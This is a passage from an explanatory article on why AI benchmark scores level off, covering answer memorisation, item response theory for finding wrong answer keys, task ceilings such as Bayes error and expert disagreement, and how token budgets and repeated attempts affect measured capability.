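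The model may also have been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized of SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the new line of code and the exact line numbers of the change.

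The total score doesn't show whether a model guessed well or remembered the answers, but the individual solutions can help. If a model's code contains an unusual name that appears in the hidden tests and nowhere in the task, memory is the more likely explanation. A model that guessed should also do about as well on similar flawed tasks written after its training ended, while a model that relied on memory should do worse.

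A model can even match wrong keys that it has never seen. If the same annotators wrote a benchmark's training examples and test questions, a model trained on those examples can pick up the annotators' habits, including bad ones. SFT CodeS-15B may have learned to leave out DISTINCT this way, although it could also have made the mistake independently.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination*, an independently published critique, probably overstates the errors in GPQA Diamond when it claims that at least 26% of the questions are defective. If 26% of the keys were wrong, the model that leads the Artificial Analysis ranking with 96.3% would have to match at least 86% of the wrong keys, whereas random guesses would match about a quarter. Memorised answers could in principle produce such a high match rate, since the questions are public. But each question entered the set only after two independent experts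 had given the same answer as the key, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes, so an error rate of 26% was unlikely from the start.

This model misses about seven of the 198 questions. If it matches wrong keys no more often than a random guesser would, probably no more than about ten keys are wrong. Specialists could recheck the seven disputed questions in a few days. To find wrong keys that the model matches, they would also need to check a random sample of the other 191.

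## Can the pattern of right and wrong answers reveal broken items?

A few specialists can recheck seven disputed GPQA Diamond questions, but not every item on a benchmark with thousands, so auditors need a way to decide which items to check first. The models' results can help, because strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound item. If weak models match the answer key about as often as random guessing would, and strong models almost never match it, the key is probably wrong.

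Item response theory (IRT) turns this idea into a calculation. It is a family of statistical models that use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every item's properties together. Researchers developed it for human exams, but the test-takers can also be AI models.

### From one parameter to four

The simplest IRT model is the logistic curve from the earlier example of steady progress. With σ(x) as shorthand for 1 / (1 + e^−x), the chance of success for ability θ and difficulty b is

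P = σ(θ − b)

This one-parameter model gives every item an equally steep curve. In practice, some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones sharply and others barely do, so the two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1, the chance of success rises from 27% for a test-taker one unit below the item's difficulty to 73% for one a unit above it. With a = 3, it rises from 5% to 95%.

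Both models assume that a hopeless test-taker scores zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. The three-parameter model therefore adds a lower asymptote, c, which is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The four-parameter model also adds an upper asymptote, d:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

The upper asymptote, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily able test-taker's response matches the key. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* that the simpler models are special cases of this one. Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a = 1 gives the one-parameter model.

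Suppose a four-option item has a = 1 and c = 0.25, and a test-taker's ability is two units above its difficulty, which gives σ(2) = 0.881. If d = 1, the chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.881, or 91%. If d = 0.7, it is 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.881, or 65%, and it stays below 70% no matter how able the test-taker is.

| Ability minus difficulty | d = 1 | d = 0.7 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 33.9% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
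| 0 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 69.2% | 0.4% |

A wrong key would produce something like the last column, where success falls as ability rises.

A benchmark's attainable maximum is the average of d over all its items. The earlier formula for a perfect model's score, 1 − e·(1 − q), is the case where sound items have d = 1 and items with wrong keys have d = q. If researchers could estimate d accurately for every item, they could calculate a benchmark's ceiling from the models' results alone.

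### Why the upper asymptote is hard to estimate

*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) introduced an upper asymptote, d, to allow for able people who miss easy questions, perhaps because they are anxious or distracted, or because they misread the question. Without it, a single slip on an easy question counts as strong evidence of low ability.

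Barton and Lord tried the new parameter, d, on four data sets. It improved the fit in only two of them and generally left the students' estimated abilities unchanged. According to Meng, Xu and colleagues in *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*, Barton and Lord had set d to a single value slightly below 1 for the whole test instead of estimating it for each item. The four-parameter model then attracted little interest for nearly 30 years. Zhang and colleagues think this was mainly because the extra parameter made estimation harder.

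Estimating d is hard because only test-takers far above an item's difficulty provide much information about it. As a rough guide, Meng and colleagues count those whose ability exceeds b + 2/a, the point where σ reaches 0.88. In one simulation, they gave 20 items to 1,000 test-takers whose abilities followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an item with b = −0.48 and a = 0.92, about 45 of the 1,000 would be above that point, which is 1.7. When the analysis assumed almost nothing about d in advance, the typical error in the estimate was 0.05. For an item with b = 1.60 and a = 0.49, the point is 5.7, which in practice nobody reaches, and the typical error was 0.18. That item's true d was 0.90, so an estimate of 0.72 would not have been unusual.

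Meng and colleagues also analysed a real reading test with 2,000 test-takers. On one of its 50 items, the chance of success levelled off near 85%. The three-parameter model, whose curve has to approach 100%, gave this item a very low discrimination, as if it hardly separated good readers from poor ones. Adding d to the model showed that the item separated them much better. Culpepper (2015), in *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, estimated both asymptotes from a larger sample of 7,491 adolescents who answered survey questions about bullying.

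AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted the four-parameter model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using results from 12 AI models. Twelve right-or-wrong results can form only 4,096 different patterns, so at least nine in ten of the items have the same record as some other item, and the results provide no basis for giving items with the same record different values of d. The estimates of d stayed much the same when Zhou and colleagues used only some of the items, with correlations of at least 0.90. But they didn't vary the models in that check, and a different set of 12 might have produced quite different values.

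### Rising curves and falling curves

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from a small open-weight model to the leading developers' flagships. Land and Bikel left out near-duplicate models, so no two models' records of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Three of the benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, are multiple-choice tests of science or mathematics. In the other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), a model reads a request and two or four responses to it, and must pick the response that the key lists as best.

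Estimating all of the roughly 80,000 parameters at once could easily have produced a poor solution, so Land and Bikel worked in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which models that did well on related items also tended to succeed. At this stage they set d to 1 and c to the chance of guessing correctly. The selection left out 97% of the items that later looked mislabelled, which kept most wrong keys from distorting the ability scale. They then held the abilities fixed and estimated a, b, c and d separately for each of 19,164 items.

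The estimates of d bunched at the extremes, above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, so d was of little use for ranking items within either group. It could also be misleading. One RewardBench 2 item with a wrong answer key got a d of 0.73 because the search had stopped at a solution that was better than its close neighbours but not the best overall.

Land and Bikel solved this by fitting each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. With d = 1 the curve can rise with ability or stay flat, and with d = 0 it can fall or stay flat. The indicator of a label error is the difference in fit:

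Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood: the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to a model's actual result, averaged over all models. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better.

Suppose the 114 models form three equal groups by ability, and all answer a two-option item. The answers of 19 of the 38 weakest models match the key, as do those of 11 of the middle 38 and 2 of the strongest 38. A rising curve can fit these results no better than a flat line at the overall rate of 28%, which gives ℓ = −0.5936. A falling curve can pass through the rates of all three groups, which gives ℓ = −0.5003. The difference, Δℓ, is an average of 0.0933 per model. Over all 114 models, the falling curve therefore makes the observed results about 40,000 times as probable as the flat line does.

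In the actual data, Δℓ was positive for 874 items, about 5% of the total. Of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% were mislabelled, excluding those with no clear best answer. Ranking the items by lowest d instead gave 87%.

A much simpler method did almost as well. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, while counting disagreement among all the models gave only 73.5%. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the strongest models. The advantage of curve-fitting depends on the size of the panel. With 29 models, 90% of the top 100 items ranked by curve-fitting were mislabelled, compared with 86% for the simple count. With seven models, the simple count did better, at 75% compared with 71%.

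### Three recurring kinds of error

Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, apart from those in GPQA Diamond. Most often, the answer key followed a mechanical rule that had little to do with quality. For example, the hardest part of RM-Bench pairs a short, correct response with a long, polished one that contains a planted error, to test whether models prefer style to substance. But some of the short responses are too short to be useful. In one item, the task was to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The response marked as better restated the task in a single sentence, while the one marked as worse contained a working program. Δℓ was positive for 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hardest set of chat questions.

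Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one calculus problem about how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls, the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, turned the problem into a question with ten options, some written by a language model, and in the process the answer key became 198.7 metres. JudgeBench then copied the wrong key.

The remaining items had no single best answer. In one mathematics question, two of the four options were the same point, (4, π), and differed only by a space in the underlying code.

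### How reliable is the 95% figure?

The 95% figure depends on labels from a language model. Because people could not review some 20,000 items, Land and Bikel had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key, then classify the item as correct, mislabelled or subjective. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may share the mistakes of the strong models whose disagreement raises Δℓ. Removing it from the panel of 114 left the ranking almost unchanged, but this does not rule out errors it shares with the others. Land and Bikel checked the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes classified an item as correct when "subjective" would have been a better label.

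The analysis assumed that every GPQA Diamond key was correct, because judging the questions takes specialist knowledge. Six of the 165 items analyzed had a positive Δℓ and so counted as false alarms, although some of their keys may be wrong. For example, in a genomics question about common sources of error that are hard to spot, the key lists two of four pitfalls, while many models add a third. Only one of the six items was among the top 200, so the assumption hardly affects the 95%.

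By GPT-5.4's labels, the indicator also misses a little under half of the faulty items. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the 874 items with a positive Δℓ (about 710) as mislabelled or subjective, but also 3% of the other 18,290 (roughly 550). Auditors can use the indicator to choose which items to check first, but the share of items it flags is a poor estimate of a benchmark's error rate.

### Wrong, ambiguous or too hard

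A low d shows only that strong models keep failing to match the key. The key may be wrong, the question may have more than one defensible answer, or the item may be too hard for every model in the panel. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 factual questions, came ninth when Zhou and colleagues ranked 11 benchmarks by d. The cause could be wrong keys or obscure facts that none of the 12 models had learned.

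The models' actual answers can often help separate these explanations. Suppose ten strong models all miss a four-option question. If each had guessed at random among the three options marked wrong, all ten would pick the same one only about once in 20,000 tries. Agreement on the same option therefore suggests a common cause, such as an error in the answer key. If the answers are scattered, the question is more likely to be too hard.

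Agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong, though. In one arithmetic problem, James hires a horse-drawn carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The key is $75, which assumes $30 for each of the last two hours. Most models, including every frontier reasoning model, doubled the price again for the last hour and answered $105. Land and Bikel find the models' reading more natural but classify the item as subjective, because both readings are possible.

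Items that every model fails provide no information about the shape of the curve. A curve with d = 0 can predict these failures, but so can one with d = 1 if c is zero and the item's difficulty is far above every model's ability. The two fit equally well, so Δℓ is close to zero. Land and Bikel therefore removed all items on which every generative model had given the same answer. On 27 of these, the shared answer differed from the key. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective.

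None of the 27 was simply too hard, but nearly all had only two options. On such an item, 108 generative models guessing at random would match the key about 54 times, so difficulty alone can't explain why all of them failed. On tests with open answers, such as FrontierMath, guessing rarely works. A problem too hard for every model and a problem with a wrong key can then both have a success rate of zero at every level of ability, so checking whether success rises or falls with ability can't distinguish them.

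For tests with open answers, auditors have to compare the actual answers or wait for stronger models. If new models begin to match the key without having memorised it, the item was probably sound but hard. If they converge on a different answer, auditors should check the key.

### Models that make the same mistakes

IRT assumes that models of equal ability fail independently. But many AI models have learned from the same texts or belong to the same family, so they often fail together. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their 114 models therefore carry less information than 114 independent test-takers would. In the example with three groups of 38, the falling curve made the results about 40,000 times as probable. If the models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the factor would be about six.

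The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. The panel included six reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. These models did better than their own average on most of the benchmarks that ask for the best response, and worse on the mathematics tests. An item that tests an unusual skill could look broken only because the models that have the skill rank low overall.

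A trap that catches mainly strong models is harder to detect. Weak models guess, while strong ones choose the same plausible but wrong option, so success falls with ability even though the answer key is right. Land and Bikel suggest that this happened with the six GPQA Diamond questions, whose wrong options were meant to mislead people without expert knowledge. A trap and a wrong key can produce identical results, and adding more models does not help if they all make the same mistake. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the panel of models, such as a specialist's judgment, a proof or a program that checks the answer.

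A wrong key can also go undetected when models share the same mistake. On the four benchmarks that ask for the best response, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that the indicator had flagged, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks, and its developers may also have tuned it towards those benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check, because the training data are not public. One such model has little influence on a panel of 114. But if most strong models had learned the same wrong answers, success on those items would rise with ability, and the wrong keys would look correct in the fitted curves.

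## What is the best score anyone could get on the task itself?

A task ceiling can make a score of 100% impossible even after every wrong answer key is corrected, because some questions are about partly random events and others are about matters on which qualified people disagree.

### Chance in the outcome

Suppose the rain benchmark from the earlier example covers 100 towns with different prospects. Each question comes with weather data, from which a perfect forecaster can work out the chance of rain but nothing more. In 50 towns one outcome has a 90% chance, in 30 it has a 70% chance, and in the last 20 the weather is a coin toss. Half of the towns in each group lean towards rain and half towards dry weather, apart from the coin tosses. Giving the likelier answer every time is right, on average, in

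50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5 = 76 towns.

Statisticians call the other 24% the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any method can achieve with the available information. If the towns are far enough apart for their weather to be independent, chance gives the score a standard error of about 4 points, so a perfect forecaster will sometimes score 80% or more.

The Bayes error depends on what information the question includes. If adding radar images made the 20 50-50 cases predictable with 90% accuracy, the ceiling would rise from 76% to 84%, even though no forecaster had become more skilful.

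A model can also reach the accuracy ceiling before its forecasts are perfect. A timid forecaster who gives the likelier outcome a 60% chance in every town is right just as often as the perfect one. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), distinguishes them. Lower is better, and the timid forecaster gets 0.208 while the perfect one gets 0.158, so even perfect forecasts can't reach zero.

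### Experts who disagree

Disagreement between graders limits the best possible score much as chance does. Suppose that 80% of experts prefer the first of two essays and 20% prefer the second. If the answer key records the opinion of one expert picked at random, the best possible answer matches it 80% of the time. Two experts picked at random agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the rate of agreement between experts is not a ceiling on the model's score.

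Asking more experts raises the highest possible score. If the answer key records the majority view of five experts, the best answer matches it 94% of the time. But a score against this key measures how well a model predicts majority opinion, and the experts in the minority may not be wrong.

### Unreliable judges

Benchmarks for writing or open-ended advice often have no stored answers. Human or AI judges rate the responses instead, and researchers check the ratings by correlating one judge's with another's. Random errors in either set of ratings lower the correlation. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, worked out by how much in 1904:

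observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than random error. Random errors make each set of ratings more spread out, but if the errors in two sets are unrelated, they don't make the sets move together. Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the highest correlation to expect between the two sets is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

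Suppose human ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and an AI judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.9. The maximum correlation between them is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85, even if the judge has a perfect sense of quality. An observed correlation of 0.80 is therefore 94% of the maximum. Averaging the ratings of three people per response would raise the human reliability to 0.92 and the maximum to 0.91.

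The formula assumes that the two judges make unrelated errors. If the people and the AI judge both favour long responses, that shared bias can push the correlation between their ratings above 0.85. Repeat runs of the same AI judge are also a poor way to estimate its reliability, since a judge that always rewards length will look very consistent. Comparing different judges is safer, although they can share a bias too.

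The limit of 0.85 applies to the correlation across individual responses, not to a benchmark score. A model's average over hundreds of responses can be quite reliable even if each rating is noisy, because random errors largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors in one direction, so a pass–fail judge that rejects 5% of good responses limits a perfect model to a score of 95%, however many items the benchmark has.

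### A ceiling from information theory

Majumdar brings missing information and disagreement together in one theory, published in July 2026. Each task has an input X, such as a prompt, and a target output Y. Majumdar defines the task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. R* is 1 if the input fully determines the output and 0 if it provides no information about the output.

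The main theorem follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A model receives only the input, so its output cannot carry more information about the target than the input does, whatever the model's size or design. Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a resolvable part, such as missing facts that more tests can supply in medical diagnosis, and a subjective part, such as uncertainty from readers' tastes in creative writing, which no extra context can settle. A second theorem shows that extra context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by no more than the resolvable part.

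These theorems are sound, but R* is not a maximum score. In the rain example, the forecaster starts with one bit of uncertainty per town, and the data remove 0.30 bits on average. R* is therefore 0.30, while the highest attainable accuracy is 76%. R* also depends on which outputs count as the same. Many different programs can do the same job, so R* reaches 1 for a programming task only if all programs that pass the tests count as one answer.

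The theory also predicts that long outputs fail more often, but this prediction depends mostly on two assumptions. Majumdar assumes that every token carries at least some fixed risk ε of a fatal error, and that later text never repairs an earlier mistake. The chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is then at most e^(−εL). With a risk of one in a thousand, that limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. The second assumption fails when a model runs its code, sees an error and fixes it. Majumdar allows for this by adding an outside verifier that corrects the text along the way, which slows the decline.

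Majumdar did not test whether any model stops improving at the predicted ceiling. The first of the paper's two numerical illustrations, the comparison of top scores in mathematics and writing, relies on the saturation index and so cannot locate a ceiling. The second measures how strongly tokens depend on one another in 32-token samples from five datasets, using a simpler measure than the one in the theory. In code and mathematics the dependence was mostly between nearby tokens, while in news summaries and stories it was weak but spread across the whole sample. This fits the theory's account of how kinds of task differ, but it doesn't give a value of R* for any of them. Testing the prediction would require having several experts answer the same items, estimating the ceiling from their disagreements, and checking whether later models level off there.

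### Why a human score is not a ceiling

Experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond. Models have since scored more than 30 points higher, so the experts' accuracy was not the highest possible score on the task.

An average human score is a poor guide to the task's limit, partly because people specialise. If each expert taking a four-subject exam gets 90% in one subject and 40% in the other three, their average is 52.5%, but a team that gives each question to the right specialist scores 90%. A model trained on all four subjects may do as well as the team, or better.

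The baseline also depends on whom researchers test and which attempts they count. Rein told AXRP that, to estimate how long tasks take people, METR looked for people with reasonable expertise in the field and averaged only the successful attempts. Testing random members of the public would have given a very different and much less useful number.

### The best possible result

Games and optimisation problems can have a best possible result even when they involve no chance or matters of taste. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no program can average more than half a point per game against a perfect opponent. It can score more against opponents who make mistakes, so the highest attainable score depends on the opponent.

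In an optimisation problem, the best possible score lies between the best score anyone has achieved and the tightest bound anyone has proved. When the two are far apart, a long run without improvement is weak evidence that the limit is near. One such problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. OpenAI disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a positive constant. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

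We can't use Majumdar's R* to locate limits of this kind. A precisely stated mathematics problem has R* = 1 because the statement determines the answer, but we can't work out from that how to find the answer or how good it will be.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing, is the clearest example of a plateau that was not a limit. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or eight when n = 2. Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, and discovered that seven were enough (Quanta Magazine, 2021). His method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The number of operations then grows as n^2.81, since 2^2.81 is about 7.

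The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The smallest power that any method can reach, up to an arbitrarily small margin, is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.376. Nearly four decades of further work have lowered it only to 2.371177. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been "extremely difficult to obtain".

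Many researchers nevertheless expected the true value to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues expressed "extreme confidence" in that answer over the decades. Aaronson was sceptical, having seen no strong argument for 2 or for any higher value.

OpenAI ended the plateau in the autumn of 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, dates a bound of 2.258 to September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, to October. The new approach starts from the fact that multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of a × b. OpenAI's 13-page proof established that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes, it did not construct one.

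Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an explicit algorithm. Its basic step obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the step enough times gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is lower than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and with c = 1,000 it is 2.251. The values approach 9/4 but never fall below it.

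That asymptote could still have been a limit of the method alone. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the argument can give an exponent below 9/4. Different ingredients might have given a lower exponent, just as OpenAI had reached a lower one than the older line of work that stalled near 2.37.

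On November 24, 2026, OpenAI ruled that out by proving that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, mathematicians could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

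The best earlier lower bounds showed only that the work exceeds n² by a constant factor, such as 2.5n², which left an exponent of 2 possible. Aaronson found the new lower bound even more surprising than the value itself, because he had expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be nearly as hard as proving that P ≠ NP.

Past results suggested a limit of 2.37 and experts expected 2, but both were wrong. Four decades of tiny gains could not have shown that the limit was 0.12 below the plateau. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, had plateaued for even longer, at about N log N operations since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved, on the same night, that the number of operations needed is close to N times the square root of log N.

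The proof establishes how the work grows for very large matrices, but not the best result at any particular size. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because it helps only with matrices far too large to be of practical use. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n × n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 100 that is 15,812, compared with a million for the schoolbook method. If a benchmark scored algorithms on how few multiplications they used at that size, the best attainable score would still be unknown.

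## Is the model at its limit, or was it given too little time and help?

Scores can also level off because the test stops models before they have finished. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 40 of them cannot be solved by any model in fewer than 3 million tokens. If testers cap every attempt at 1 million tokens, scores will stop rising at 60% however capable models become, and nobody could tell from the leaderboard that the cap was the cause.

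Some benchmarks cap the number of tokens a model can use on a problem. On the second version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI ends an attempt at 1 million tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer in its next message. The usual cap was once 100,000. GPT-5 scored 25% under that cap in 2025, and 29% when Epoch AI raised it tenfold. But GPT-5 had run over the lower cap on only 3% of the problems, so running out of tokens can't explain the whole gain. The rest came from chance, or from GPT-5 working differently in response to the higher cap.

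Besides the token budget, elicitation involves the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scaffold, which is the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Testers can also train the model a little further on similar tasks to bring out skills it has but rarely uses. A single tool can matter a good deal. Among the FrontierMath runs Epoch AI had collected by October 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and it was the only model that could search the web.

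### Larger token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how scores change as the inference compute budget grows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. Two covered cybersecurity, and the other five software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They did not run every model on every benchmark.

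When a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
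|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues describe both programming benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because its budget grew by little more than a third. All six models were still improving there when they reached the cap. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable of the five because it comes from only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models'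 training data.

Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests with the company Irregular, reported a similar pattern. Older models gained less from larger budgets, while models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

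A low cap can therefore make successive generations look more alike than they are. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on older ones mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The newer models also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. If a test stops models before they can solve the harder tasks, much of that progress won't appear in the score.

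### Why a cap hits long tasks hardest

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens models need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, longer tasks needed more tokens, even counting only the successful run that used the fewest. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This seems too steep, because it implies roughly 1,000 times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long, while AISI's own fitted curve implies at most about 60 times as many. Either way, a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

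One of AISI's cyber tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Two models stopped improving within the 100 million tokens allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview probably had little room to improve because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

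The token budget also changes a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. AISI measured time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

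Progress also looked faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper, and the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time also used the 2.5-million budget, but it covered models going back to late 2024, so the budget explains only part of the difference between 4.7 months and 40 to 50 days.

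The 14-hour figure is rough because only six of the cyber tasks take a person eight hours or more. AISI has kept the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons even though it "artificially lowers success rates". Without the cap, the latest models solve so many of the tasks that their horizons can't be calculated. A bigger budget therefore removes one limit on the scores, but the test may then have too few hard tasks to measure what the models can do.

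### Counting success over many attempts

Testers can also spend extra compute on separate attempts at the same item. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. If a model solves an item with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items. Take a test with two items, one that the model solves 5% of the time and one that it never solves:

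| Attempts | 5% item | 0% item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 0% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 50% |

With a single attempt, the two items look almost equally unlikely to be solved. After 50 attempts, they are easy to tell apart, and the average approaches 50%, the share of items the model can solve at all.

In practice, testers don't know p. They make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for each item as

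1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting 2/8 into the simpler formula would give 68%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives it in this form.

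If pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, rises with k, the single-attempt score was not the model's limit. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times in 2025. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run, but 46% at least once in 32. The gains shrank, though, from 5.4 points when going from one run to two to only 1.5 when going from 16 to 32, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 50%.

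To check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve one time in twenty, but not problems it would solve less often. A problem with a 1% success rate would remain unsolved after 100 attempts about 37% of the time. Epoch AI gave the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model's chance of solving it is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once.

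Errors later found in FrontierMath weaken the evidence further. At the audit's rate of 43%, about four of the ten problems would have been faulty, and a model could have solved those correctly every time without getting credit.

### Lucky guesses

A rising pass@k curve can also come from guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, therefore leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

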